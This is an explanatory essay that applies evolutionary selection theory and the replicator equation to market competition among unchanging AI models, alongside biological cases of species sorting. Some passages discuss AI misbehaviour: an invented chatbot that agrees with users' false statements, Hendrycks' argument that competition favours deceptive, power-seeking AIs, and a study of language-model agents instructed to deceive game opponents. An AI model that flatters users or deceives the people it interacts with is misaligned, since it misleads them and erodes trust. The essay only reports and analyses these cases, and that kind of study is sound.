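# Selection among existing AI models without new variation: sorting, selection and open-ended adaptation

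## Competing AI models that do not change

Several AI models usually compete for the same users, and over time some gain traffic while others lose it. This can change the average behaviour users encounter even if none of the models change. Evolutionary biologists study similar shifts in the make-up of populations whose members stay the same, and some writers on AI have used their theory to predict where competition between AI systems will lead. Whether the theory applies to AI depends on what kind of process the shift in traffic is.

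An invented market has three chatbot models, A, B and C, which their developers trained once and never changed. The models differ only in how often they go along with a user's false statement. A does so 10 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 40 percent. In January each model handles 100 billion tokens a week (a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and companies measure use in tokens). By December the market has grown fourfold, and C has most of it.

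| Model | Goes along with a false statement | Tokens a week, January | Share, January | Tokens a week, December | Share, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100 billion | 33% | 60 billion | 5% |
| B | 20% | 100 billion | 33% | 180 billion | 15% |
| C | 40% | 100 billion | 33% | 960 billion | 80% |

Suppose that users make false statements equally often per token whichever model they use. In January the models agreed with about 23 percent of these statements, the plain average of their three rates. In December they agreed with 0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.80 × 40, or 35.5 percent. Someone who saw only the averages could easily conclude that chatbots had become more servile during the year, although none of them had.

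### What stays fixed

A language model is a function that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token. Its weights are the numbers inside that function, billions of them in a large model, and training sets their values. Once training ends, the developer saves the weights to a file, and the model is frozen as long as nobody edits that file. Deployment means loading copies of the file onto computers and letting people send requests to them. A frozen model can still answer the same question differently each time, because the software normally picks each token by a weighted random draw. The probabilities behind the draw do not change, and the 10, 20 and 40 percent in the table are probabilities of this kind.

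Some commercial providers sell models that stay fixed after release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for developers who use its Claude models, states that each model ID refers to one snapshot, that Anthropic does not change that snapshot's weights or configuration, and that any updated version gets a new ID. Older IDs include the snapshot's date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. IDs from the 4.6 generation on have no date, but they carry the same guarantee and do not point to whichever model is newest. Some earlier models also have aliases that can move between snapshots. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the latest dated snapshot of that version, so a developer who uses this alias may get a different model without having changed anything.

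Snapshots with the same date are also identical on every platform that offers them, according to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They cited Anthropic's promise and ran all twenty agents of each simulated market on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that the agents differed only in their written instructions.

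The promise does not cover everything a user sees. Anthropic notes that the system around the weights can change, including the safety classifiers and token-sampling logic, and that these changes occasionally cause small differences in behaviour under the same model ID. The three-model market does not include such differences.

A *type* is a kind of thing whose copies are alike in the traits under study. Here it usually means one model with one set of weights, so ten thousand copies of model A all belong to a single type. Brand names are a poor guide to types. OpenRouter, for example, passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models and ranks those models by use. Its *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data up to 15 September 2026, lists two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash separately, 0423 with 4.32 trillion tokens and 0731 with 11.5 trillion. These are two types, and adding their figures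 together would make them look like a single product whose behaviour drifts as customers move from one version to the other.

*Share* is the fraction of all use that goes to one type. It depends on the unit of use, and OpenRouter warns that its token totals do not measure requests, users or money spent. If C gives longer answers than the other models, it could have 80 percent of the tokens in the invented market but well under 80 percent of the conversations.

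Real shifts can be as large as the invented one. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it reported that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. But GPT-5.2 was a new model, and OpenAI had shaped it partly in response to people who missed GPT-4o's warmth. New releases also changed which open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, people used. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers a little over a year of OpenRouter traffic. Early on, two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-weight tokens. By late 2025 no single model had more than a quarter, and much of the difference had gone to newcomers such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, some of which reached large-scale use within weeks of release.

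In real markets, customers switch between existing models while developers add new ones. The three-model market leaves out the additions, which makes it unrealistic but shows what competition does without new models.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes them as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection. The first is that individuals in a population vary in form, physiology or behaviour. The second is that the different kinds differ in fitness, so they survive and reproduce at different rates. The third is that fitness is heritable, which Lewontin defined as a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to later generations. He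 wrote that a population will undergo evolutionary change while all three principles hold.

The list is deliberately general. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would do as well as genes. He also did not require scarcity. In his example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and natural selection occurs if one strain divides faster than the other. Suppose the strains start out equal in number, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After two hours, the fast strain has doubled six times and the slow one four times, so the fast strain makes up 80 percent of the cells. After ten hours, it outnumbers the slow strain by about a thousand to one, although no cell has harmed another and no new kind of cell has appeared.

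Model B is like the slow strain. Its traffic rose by 80 percent over the year, but it lost more than half its share because the whole market quadrupled. *Fitness*, for an AI model, can therefore mean the rate at which its use grows or shrinks, and a model gains share only when its use grows faster than the total. Counting offspring per parent would show no difference in fitness between the two strains, because each dividing cell of either strain leaves two daughters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry reports a case like this, which it credits to Godfrey-Smith, as a counterexample to Lewontin's list. The counterexample works only if fitness means the number of offspring, regardless of how quickly they are produced.

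The invented market seems to meet all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The three models differ in how readily they agree with a mistaken user, and their use grows at different rates. The heredity condition also seems to be met, because when demand for C rises, its developer loads the same file onto more machines, and each new copy has exactly the same tendencies as the old ones. Lewontin described heredity as a correlation in fitness in 1970 and as a resemblance in traits in 1978, but the change makes no difference for exact copies in the same market.

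A company does the copying for model C, but that alone doesn't rule out calling it reproduction. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that viruses evolve even though they depend on a host for their entire copying machinery.

Hintze's conclusion about copied weight files is harder to reconcile with Lewontin's list. He compared several ways a language model might reproduce. The simplest is copying the file, which other researchers had already shown to work, and he wrote that it "replicates; cannot evolve". An exact copy adds no variation, and selection requires variation. The conflict mostly disappears because Hintze was describing the descendants of a single model, which are all identical, while the market contains three such families that differ from one another.

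All of that variation existed in January, and competition reduces it. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) makes the general point that natural selection alone leaves a population more uniform over time. In the invented market, two tokens picked at random come from different models 67 percent of the time in January and about 34 percent of the time in December. If C keeps growing faster than the other models, the figure will keep falling towards zero.

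### Evolution as a change in frequencies

Biologists also use a shorter test, probably the most widespread definition of evolution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolution* entry explains it, a population evolves whenever an allele becomes more or less common between one generation and the next. Alleles are alternative forms of a gene. If we replace "allele" with "model" and "generation" with "month", the market has evolved, because C's share of use rose from a third to four fifths.

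This definition is easy to meet, as biologists recognise. It covers changes caused by chance, migration or mutation as well as by natural selection, so meeting it does not show why the frequencies changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it leaves out the emergence of new species and their new characteristics, although biologists mean it to underlie those larger changes too. The biologist John Endler's 1986 definition explicitly includes the origin of variants as well as their spread. In the market, existing variants spread but no new ones arise, so any chatbot behaviour that users encounter in December is one that some users already encountered in January.

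Lewontin's list also doesn't separately require that new traits keep arising. In the 1985 wording that the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces, he called the three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient" for evolution by natural selection. By that wording, three unchanging AI models and a year of customers switching between them are enough. But people who hear the word "evolution" tend to think of new traits such as wings and eyes.

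### Two questions about the shift

An *adaptation* is a trait that became common because it helped its bearers survive or multiply in their surroundings. *New variation* means types or heritable traits that were absent from the set at the start. *Open-ended adaptation* is the continued production of new and better-fitted traits, not limited by the types that existed at the start. In Darwin's account of the eye, for example, many rounds of selection turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye, with each round improving slightly on the last.

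The table would look the same whether or not the models' own traits caused the shift. C may have won because people like a chatbot that agrees with them. Or a phone maker may have installed C on every handset, in which case a readiness to argue would have spread just as fast as C's readiness to agree. Biologists call any pattern of unequal success "sorting" and use "selection" only when differences in traits cause the pattern.

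The shift alone cannot produce anything that was not there at the start. In the invented market, the average rate of agreement can rise from 35.5 percent to 40 percent if C takes the whole market, but no higher, because an average of three numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. Reaching 50 percent would require a fourth model, or a change to one of the three or to the way people use it.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), a prominent warning about AI, applies Lewontin's conditions to AI systems and concludes that competition will tend to favour deceptive and power-seeking ones. If competition among existing models can only spread traits that some model already has, shifting market shares are evidence that a dangerous model could become common once somebody has built it, but not that the market would produce one by itself.

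## How shares shift when the set of types is fixed

The replicator equation describes how the shares of competing types change when each type's use grows at its own rate and no new type enters. It implies that competition among existing models can only spread what some model already has. Biologists use the equation as a basic model of natural selection, and other researchers have applied it to financial markets and language models.

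### From growth rates to shares

Let nᵢ stand for the weekly tokens that go to model i, and fᵢ for the model's fitness, the rate at which its use grows. If fᵢ stays constant, use grows exponentially:

nᵢ(t) = nᵢ(0) exp(fᵢt)

Here t is time in months, and exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. A fitness of 0.05 means growth of about 5 percent a month. A fitness of 0.20 means about 22 percent, because the growth compounds within the month.

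The share of model i is pᵢ = nᵢ/N, where N is the total number of tokens. This total grows at the average fitness F, in which each model counts in proportion to its share, so F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ and so on through the list. When the top of a fraction grows at rate fᵢ and the bottom at rate F, the fraction itself grows at rate fᵢ − F. The share therefore changes as follows:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − F)

This is the replicator equation, and *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) derives it in the same way. A model gains share while its fitness is above average and loses share while it is below. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives an equivalent form, in which the logarithm of a share changes at the rate fᵢ − F. In the invented market, model B's use rose by 80 percent, which raised its natural log by 0.59, while the whole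 market grew fourfold, which raised its log by 1.39. The log of B's share therefore fell by 0.80, which took the share from 33 percent to 15 percent.

With constant fitness, the equation has an exact solution. The share of model i at time t is proportional to pᵢ(0) exp(fᵢt), its starting share times its growth factor. Dividing this product by its sum over all models gives the share itself. If a boom adds the same amount to every model's growth rate, the extra factor cancels and the shares are the same as they would be without the boom.

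Suppose a second market has three models, Flat, Slow and Fast. Flat starts with 60 percent of use and doesn't grow. Slow starts with 30 percent and has a fitness of 0.05 a month, and Fast starts with 10 percent and has a fitness of 0.20. After 12 months the growth factors are 1, 1.82 and 11.02. Multiplying these by the starting shares gives 60, 54.7 and 110.2, which add up to 224.9, so the new shares are about 27, 24 and 49 percent.

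| Month | Flat | Slow | Fast | Average fitness | Variance in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.035 | 0.0035 |
| 12 | 26.7% | 24.3% | 49.0% | 0.110 | 0.0081 |
| 24 | 4.4% | 7.2% | 88.4% | 0.180 | 0.0030 |
| 36 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 98.2% | 0.197 | 0.0005 |

Fast overtakes Flat after nine months, when its use has grown sixfold. Slow gains share at first, because its fitness of 0.05 is above the average of 0.035. But the average rises as Fast's share grows, and it passes 0.05 after about three and a half months. Slow's share peaks then at 31 percent and declines afterward, even though its use keeps growing by 5 percent a month. Someone who looked only at market share might wrongly conclude that Slow had got worse in the fourth month.

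### What a fixed set cannot do

A type that starts with a share of zero stays at zero, because the exact solution multiplies its starting share by a growth factor. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) shows that the solution keeps an exponential form even when fitness varies with the make-up of the population, so a share is always its starting value times some positive number. A model that nobody has built therefore cannot gain share, however well conditions would suit it. For the same reason, a share that starts above zero never reaches zero in the equation. In real markets it can, since a company can switch a model off.

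The average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Variance measures how spread out the models are: take each model's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares in proportion to share. The proof needs only the replicator equation. Because each fᵢ is constant, F changes only through the shares:

dF/dt = Σ fᵢ(dpᵢ/dt) = Σ pᵢfᵢ(fᵢ − F)

Σ means a sum over all the models. Differences from the average F cancel out, so Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − F) is zero. Subtracting F times this sum from the right-hand side therefore leaves its value unchanged and gives Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − F)², which is the variance.

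This is the simplest form of what the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. He stated it in 1930 in very general terms, as a law about the fitness of any organism, and biologists have argued ever since about what he meant. Baez recounts that the plain reading, that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, is true only under restrictive conditions. It holds, for example, when each type's fitness is constant.

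In the example, the average starts at 0.035 and at first rises by 0.0035 a month. By month 12 it is rising more than twice as fast, because Fast has become common enough to increase the variance. By month 36 nearly all use goes to one model, so little variance remains and the average rises by only 0.0005 a month.

The average fitness can never exceed 0.20, the fitness of the best starting model. The solution also shows that the average approaches 0.20 over time. In any finite set of types with constant fitness, the average likewise approaches the fitness of the best starting type but never exceeds it. Fitness in this example measures only growth in use, so a rising average does not show that Fast is the better model.

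### The limit in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely items takes three such questions, and identifying an item that had probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If we treat a type's starting share as its probability, we can measure its rise from share p to the whole market as log₂(1/p) bits. That is 3.3 bits for Fast, which began with a tenth of the market, and about 10 bits for a type that began with a thousandth.

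The same measure can track the shift while it is under way. Baez gives a standard formula for the information gained when shares change, which multiplies each type's new share by the logarithm of its new share over its old one and sums the results across types. In the example, the gain is 0.7 bits after 12 months and 2.5 bits after 24, out of an eventual 3.3. Doubling all the growth rates would halve the time this takes without adding to the total. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes a related result in genetics: the number of deaths that selection needs to carry a gene variant through a whole population does not depend on how strong the selection is, and it corresponds to the information gained.

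The geneticist Motoo Kimura introduced this way of counting in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He estimated that the ancestors of higher animals had accumulated about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. In his account, the total could grow that large because random mutations kept supplying new rare variants for selection to act on. A fixed set of models receives no new variants, so it can gain information in this way only once.

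Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, reject Kimura's formula. They consider a population with only two possible types, where the fitter one starts with a share below one half. When that type takes over, the formula gives more than one bit, and the figure grows without limit the rarer the type was at the start. But a system with two possible states can hold at most one bit, so they conclude that selection cannot have created more than that. In their view, information is how much we can learn about one thing from another, in this case about the environment from the organisms, and changes in shares do not measure that.

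I think the objection is right about the word "information", but the limit still holds because the starting list of types fixes the maximum under either measure. Kimura's formula measures how surprised someone would be by the winner if they had bet according to the starting shares. Peck and Waxman's argument caps the total at the logarithm of the number of types, which is 1.6 bits for three models and about 9 for five hundred.

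Nine bits is very little compared with the information needed to specify a model. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this comparison for companies in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). People design the complex features of a firm, which take hundreds of bits to describe, and whether the firm then goes bankrupt adds "a handful of additional bits" to the explanation of what we see. The gap is wider for language models, because training sets billions of weights and the market then chooses among a few hundred finished models.

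### The same arithmetic in Bayesian updating

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising the probabilities of competing hypotheses when new evidence arrives. We multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence, and then divide by the total over all hypotheses so that the results add up to one. The replicator equation in discrete steps works the same way. We multiply each type's share by its fitness, here its growth factor over the step, and then divide by the average fitness. Harper and the statistician Cosma Shalizi noticed the match independently in 2009.

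The three-model market can therefore be read as an inference problem. Suppose three hypotheses have prior probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and we observe something that had a 9 percent chance of occurring under the first, 16.5 percent under the second and 100 percent under the third. The revised probabilities are 27, 24 and 49 percent, the same as the market shares after 12 months.

Bayesian updating shifts belief among a fixed set of hypotheses without adding new ones. A hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the evidence, just as an absent type stays absent. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), Shalizi describes updating as natural selection without variation, acting in a fluctuating environment. Much of his paper concerns the case where every available hypothesis is wrong. Under his conditions, belief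 then moves toward the hypotheses closest to the truth and can become highly concentrated on them.

The ceiling does not apply in one of Shalizi's examples. The data are a stream of zeros and ones in which runs of ones between zeros always have an even length. The hypotheses are models that predict the next digit from the last few, and the starting set includes models with every finite length of memory. None is exactly right, but a longer memory always allows a better approximation, so belief keeps moving to models with longer memories and never settles. Reweighting alone produces endless improvement here because the set contained infinitely many ever-better hypotheses from the beginning. The ceiling still applies to a market with a finite number of models.

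The match has limits in biology too. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, points out that it holds only for pure selection in infinite populations. Chance matters in a small population, and mutation breaks the match. He also repeats Shalizi's caution that many processes besides Bayesian updating follow the replicator equation, so a population that obeys it need not be inferring anything. Harper adds that the replicator equation is more general than Bayesian updating, since a type's fitness can depend on which other types are around, while the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on how many people believe its rivals.

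### When fitness depends on the mix

So far each model's fitness has been a fixed number. This may be roughly right over a few months for a chatbot that people use alone, but it is probably wrong for AI agents that bargain or trade with one another, because an agent that does well among cooperative partners may do badly among copies of itself. Biologists call fitness frequency-dependent when it depends on how common each type is. The replicator equation keeps its form in this case, and an absent type still stays absent, but average fitness no longer has to rise.

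In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a population has two fixed types, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. They meet at random, and each type's average points determine its growth rate. If c is the share of cooperators, a cooperator averages 3c points and a defector averages 1 + 4c. The defector's average is higher by 1 + c for any mix of types, so defectors gain share until they make up nearly all of the population.

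When a share c of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 1 + 3c − c². It falls from 2.89 when 90 percent cooperate to 2.25 at 50 percent, 1.29 at 10 percent and finally 1 when no cooperators are left. Selection favours the type with the higher payoff at every moment, yet everyone ends up with a lower payoff than at the start.

Baez splits the change in average fitness into two parts, one from shifting shares and one from changes in the fitness of each type. The first part still equals the variance in fitness, as in Fisher's theorem. When half the population cooperates and half defects, cooperators get 1.5 points and defectors 3, so the variance is 0.56 and the shift toward defectors raises the average at that rate. But both types earn less as cooperators become scarce, which lowers the average at a rate of 1.31. The net rate of change is −0.75. If the fitness of each type is constant,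 the second part is zero and Fisher's theorem holds for the total change.

In rock-paper-scissors, no type wins permanently. Suppose three fixed types always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, with a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If their shares are r, p and s, rock's fitness is s − p, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. Paper's fitness is r − s, and scissors' is p − r. If the shares start at 50 percent rock, 30 percent paper and 20 percent scissors, paper grows because it beats rock, the most common type. Once paper is common, scissors grows, then rock recovers and the cycle repeats.

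The cycle never dies out, which we can prove using the product of the three shares. The logarithm of this product changes at a rate equal to the sum of the three fitnesses minus three times the average fitness. Both quantities are always zero in this game, so the product stays at its starting value of 0.03. The market therefore never reaches an even split, where the product would be 0.037, or a single winner, where it would be zero. Instead, the shares follow a closed loop, each moving between about 18 and 52 percent. The loop stays closed only if a win adds exactly as much fitness as a loss subtracts. If a win adds more, the shares spiral in toward equality. If a loss subtracts more, they spiral outward, and each type in turn comes close to taking the whole market.

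An observer of this market would see leaders rise and fall year after year, but average fitness would stay at zero and no fourth move would appear. Baez proves that even in such cases, the variance in fitness measures how fast the shares are moving (strictly, it is the square of a speed that statisticians define for probability distributions). High variance therefore means rapid change, which may or may not be improvement.

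Frequency dependence can also preserve a mixture or make the outcome depend on the starting shares. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, applies the replicator equation to two fixed kinds of trader, those who are disciplined and those who follow emotion or rules of thumb. In one version of his model, each kind benefits from the other, because disciplined traders profit from mispricing and the others gain from the liquidity and better prices that disciplined traders supply. With his illustrative numbers, the market settles at 37.5 percent disciplined traders from any mixed start. In another version, each kind makes conditions worse for the other, and disciplined traders take over if they start above 37.5 percent and disappear if they start below it. The model has not been fitted to trading data, but it shows that predicting the winner sometimes requires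 knowing the starting shares as well as the types.

### Three language-model strategies in competition

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) applied the replicator equation to a fixed set of language-model agents. They wanted to know whether deceptive agents would outcompete cooperative ones, because deployed agents might then drift toward exploitation whatever their original objectives.

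All the agents ran on one model, Kimi K2, but had different instructions. The payoff-maximising type was told only to get the highest score it could. The cooperative type was told to maximise its score without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and the deceptive type was told to mislead when this would help. A type here is therefore a model plus an objective, and the same three types were used throughout.

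The agents played open-source games, in which each agent wrote a Python program that chose its moves and could read the opponent's code. A match had ten rounds of programming, with ten moves of the underlying game in each. Between rounds, the agents could read each other's programs and revise their own. Each pairing played ten matches.

They used two underlying games. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given above, repeated so that players could reward or punish earlier behaviour. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coloured coins. A player earns a point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses two points whenever the opponent takes one. The cooperative policy is to leave the other player's coins alone.

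Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the matches to build a table of each type's average payoff against every other type. They took a type's fitness to be its average payoff against the current mix, and used the replicator equation to calculate how the shares changed. In the Coin Game, every path led to a population made up entirely of payoff-maximisers, so cooperation and deception both vanished. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable, so which one prevails depends on the starting mix. They suggest that cooperation survived there because strategies like tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, are easy to write as programs, while good play in the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time.

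This is fairly weak evidence against a general rule that deception wins. It covers one model, two games and three sets of instructions, and with ten runs per pairing, the boundary between the two stable outcomes is somewhat uncertain. The competition was also calculated from the payoff table, without any population of agents actually growing or shrinking.

The study also separates reweighting from invention. The agents produced new things only during the matches, before the replicator calculation began. For example, one deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a program that listed its possible moves, simulated the opponent's reply to each and chose the move with the best result. The table reduced each pairing to average payoffs, and the equation could then only move shares among the three objectives that the researchers had chosen.

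### Adding mutation

The replicator-mutator equation adds the possibility that a copy differs from its original. Let Qⱼₖ be the fraction of new copies of type j that turn out to be type k. The share of type k then changes as follows:

dpₖ/dt = Σⱼ pⱼfⱼQⱼₖ − pₖF

The sum includes all new copies of type k, both faithful copies of k and altered copies of other types. If all copying is exact, only the faithful copies remain and the equation reduces to the earlier one. If some copying is inexact, an absent type can appear, because when pₖ is zero the second term vanishes but the sum can still be positive.

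Suppose Fast has taken the whole market, so average fitness is stuck at 0.20. Now suppose one in a thousand of its new copies is a fourth type, which has a fitness of 0.30 and copies itself exactly. At first the fourth type gains only 0.02 percent of the market a month. Its own copying soon adds more to its share than Fast's altered copies do, and after a little over five years it has half of all use. Average fitness is by then 0.25 and rising toward 0.30, a value that no mix of Flat, Slow and Fast could have reached.

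Iacovacci works out how mutation changes Fisher's theorem. If each type has a constant fitness, the change in average fitness from one generation to the next is the sum of a selection part and a mutation part. The selection part equals the variance in fitness divided by the average, and the mutation part depends on how mutations alter fitness. (This is a special case of the Price equation.) The selection part is never negative, but the mutation part can be if altered copies tend to be less fit than their originals. When all the types present are equally fit, the selection part is zero, so only mutation can change the average. In the parallel with statistics, mutation corresponds to a step that Bayes' theorem lacks. Iacovacci credits Ömer Deniz Akyıldız's *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) with identifying this step as the prediction step of a hidden Markov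 model, in which the true state may change between observations.

Copies of a frozen AI model are exact, so the mutation term in the equation is zero. Even when mutation is included, whoever writes the equation must list the possible types in advance, including those nobody has made yet. If the list is finite and each type's fitness is constant, average fitness still has a ceiling, set by the best type that mutation can reach.

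## Sorting and selection in evolutionary biology

The replicator equation takes each type's growth rate as given, so it produces the same curve whether a type grows because of its own traits, because it belongs to something larger that is growing, or by luck. Evolutionary biologists had to tell these causes apart when they tried to explain why some groups of species grow while others shrink. In *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection* (1986), the palaeontologists Elisabeth Vrba and Stephen Jay Gould distinguished *sorting*, the pattern of unequal success, from *selection*, one process that can produce it.

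Vrba and Gould accepted that confusing sorting with selection would rarely matter if selection on organisms caused all nonrandom evolution. Anyone who had ruled out chance could then infer selection among organisms from seeing one kind outbreed another. The inference fails if genes, organisms and species can each multiply and die out at their own rates, because success at one level may be a side effect of events at another.

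### Genes, organisms and species

A species is born when a population splits off and stops interbreeding with the rest, and it dies when its last member dies. Counting these births and deaths makes sense only if each species stays recognisable for long enough. Gould and Niles Eldredge's 1972 theory of punctuated equilibrium holds that a species usually appears quickly by geological standards and then changes little for the rest of its history. Long trends in the fossil record would then come mostly from some species leaving more descendant species than others. In 1975 the palaeontologist Steven Stanley named this process species selection. Such a species resembles a frozen AI model in that it stays much the same while its numbers change, although its daughter species usually differ from it.

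Suppose that striped snails become rarer along a coast and plain ones become more common. This is sorting among organisms, and it could have at least four causes:

- Birds find striped snails easier to see and eat more of them. This is selection among organisms.
- The striped snails belong to a species that lives in a single lagoon, and species with small ranges die out more easily. The cause lies at the level of species, and biologists call its effect on organisms downward causation.
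- A stretch of DNA that makes extra copies of itself within the genome has spread through the striped snails and made them sickly. The cause lies at the level of genes, and its effect on organisms is upward causation.
- A storm happens to hit the beach where most of the striped snails live.

Someone who only counted snails could not tell these cases apart, even though the stripes affected the outcome only in the first.

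In *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection* (1999), Gould and the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd point out that sorting at a higher level always sorts the levels below it, because the extinction of a species also removes its organisms and their genes. Sorting at a lower level need not affect the higher ones. For example, a gene can multiply inside the genomes of some organisms without changing how well those organisms or their species do. Gould and Lloyd conclude that gene frequencies are the best record of evolution, since selection at any level leaves a trace in them. But they warn that treating this record as the cause confuses bookkeeping with causality.

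Chance is a more serious alternative to selection as an explanation among species than among organisms, because there are far fewer species. Suppose a group contains four species of snail, two with drifting larvae and two without, and each species has a 50 percent chance of surviving a crisis, regardless of larval type. The probability that the crisis wipes out one larval type but leaves at least one species of the other is 37.5 percent. With twenty species of each type, it is about two in a million. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, expects such "species drift" to matter often, since most groups contain few species at any one time. But he also cites Carl Simpson and Johannes Müller, who infer from the scarcity of sustained trends in the fossil record that drift among species is a minor factor.

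### African antelopes

Vrba's best-known case compares two groups of African antelopes. The alcelaphines, which include wildebeest and hartebeest, have split into many species over the past several million years, while the impala's line has hardly split. In Stanley's terms this was species selection, because one group had multiplied faster than the other.

Vrba traced the difference to the resources individual animals can use. Alcelaphines are ecological specialists, while impalas are generalists that can use a wider range of resources. When the climate changes, a specialist's habitat tends to break into patches, and the populations stranded in them may evolve into new species or die out. Impalas can live in more of the country between the patches, so their populations stay connected. Vrba compared this explanation with several others, including differences in birth rate, movement between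 populations, and chance, and found that resource use fitted the evidence best.

On this account, selection made individual wildebeest good at using a narrow range of resources, and the large number of species was a by-product. Vrba called this the *effect hypothesis*. It is a case of upward causation, in which selection among organisms produces sorting among species without selection for a trait of the species themselves.

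Which group appears more successful also depends on whether one counts species or animals. Lieberman and Vrba (1995), in *Hierarchy Theory, Selection, and Sorting*, report that the two groups contain roughly equal numbers of animals, even though one has far more species. They take this as evidence that species matter even where species selection does not operate. Selection on diet explains how each animal makes its living, but the number of species also depends on animals breeding within separate gene pools. The philosopher Todd Grantham likewise concluded that the sorting of antelope species was an incidental effect of selection on organisms, but still could not be explained at the level of organisms alone.

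The comparison works best if the impala is the alcelaphines' closest relative, because the two groups would then have had the same amount of time to diversify. Anatomy supports that relationship, but Lieberman and Vrba note that the DNA evidence available in 1995 was ambiguous.

### Turritellid snails

Some turritellids, a group of sea snails, have larvae that drift and feed in the plankton, while the larvae of others spend little or no time there. Drifting larvae carry genes between distant populations. Without them, populations become isolated more easily and should split into new species more often. Among both fossil and living turritellids, species with non-planktonic larvae outnumber the others by two or three to one. The conference abstract *Levels of selection* calls the group a classic example of species selection.

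Bruce Lieberman, Warren Allmon and Niles Eldredge tested this explanation in 1993 by building a family tree of the snails from part of one mitochondrial gene and marking each species' larval type on it. If non-planktonic larvae had sped up speciation, the trait might have arisen once, in the ancestor of a large group of species that all inherited it. The tree indicated instead that the ancestral turritellid had planktonic larvae and that lineages had switched to non-planktonic larvae at least twice. It also suggested that the switch went mostly one way, because planktonic lineages produced species of both types while non-planktonic lineages produced almost only non-planktonic species.

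One-way conversion can create a majority without any difference in success. Suppose that all species start out planktonic, that every species splits in two at each step, and that none dies out. Suppose also that one in ten daughters of planktonic species has non-planktonic larvae, and that the reverse never happens. The planktonic share then falls by a tenth at each step. After 13 steps, about three quarters of the species are non-planktonic, although neither type has split faster. In the replicator-mutator equation, all types would be equally fit and mutation would cause the whole shift. Strictly speaking, this does not involve sorting, because both types have the same birth and death rates.

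Lieberman and his colleagues suggested two reasons why conversion might go only one way. Selection on individual snails might prevent a lineage from regaining the long feeding stage once it has lost the structures needed for feeding. Alternatively, the embryos of planktonic species may set aside their reproductive cells later, which would allow a longer period in which changes to development can be inherited. Testing the second idea would require experiments on developing snails.

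The 1993 result did not completely exclude species selection. Non-planktonic lineages might have split faster after each switch, and checking this would require comparing splitting rates in the fossil record. Lieberman and Vrba judged that any such effect must be minor, because conversion alone can produce a ratio of two or three to one. This argument is weaker than direct evidence of equal rates, because showing that conversion could have produced the ratio does not show that it did.

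Sang, Friend and colleagues (2019), in *Protoconch enlargement in Western Atlantic turritelline gastropod species*, re-examined the question using four genes instead of one. Their tree had a markedly different shape, but they again concluded that the ancestor had larvae that fed in the plankton and that the other type arose within single species. They infer that the change in larvae probably did not increase speciation in the snails they sampled.

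They also proposed that the change happened because a land bridge formed between North and South America about three million years ago, cutting the western Atlantic off from nutrient-rich Pacific water. Larvae there could no longer rely on finding food, so larger eggs with more yolk became an advantage. Larval shells, whose size reflects egg size, average 368 micrometres across in the Atlantic species, 289 in living Pacific species and 271 in fossils from before the land bridge formed.

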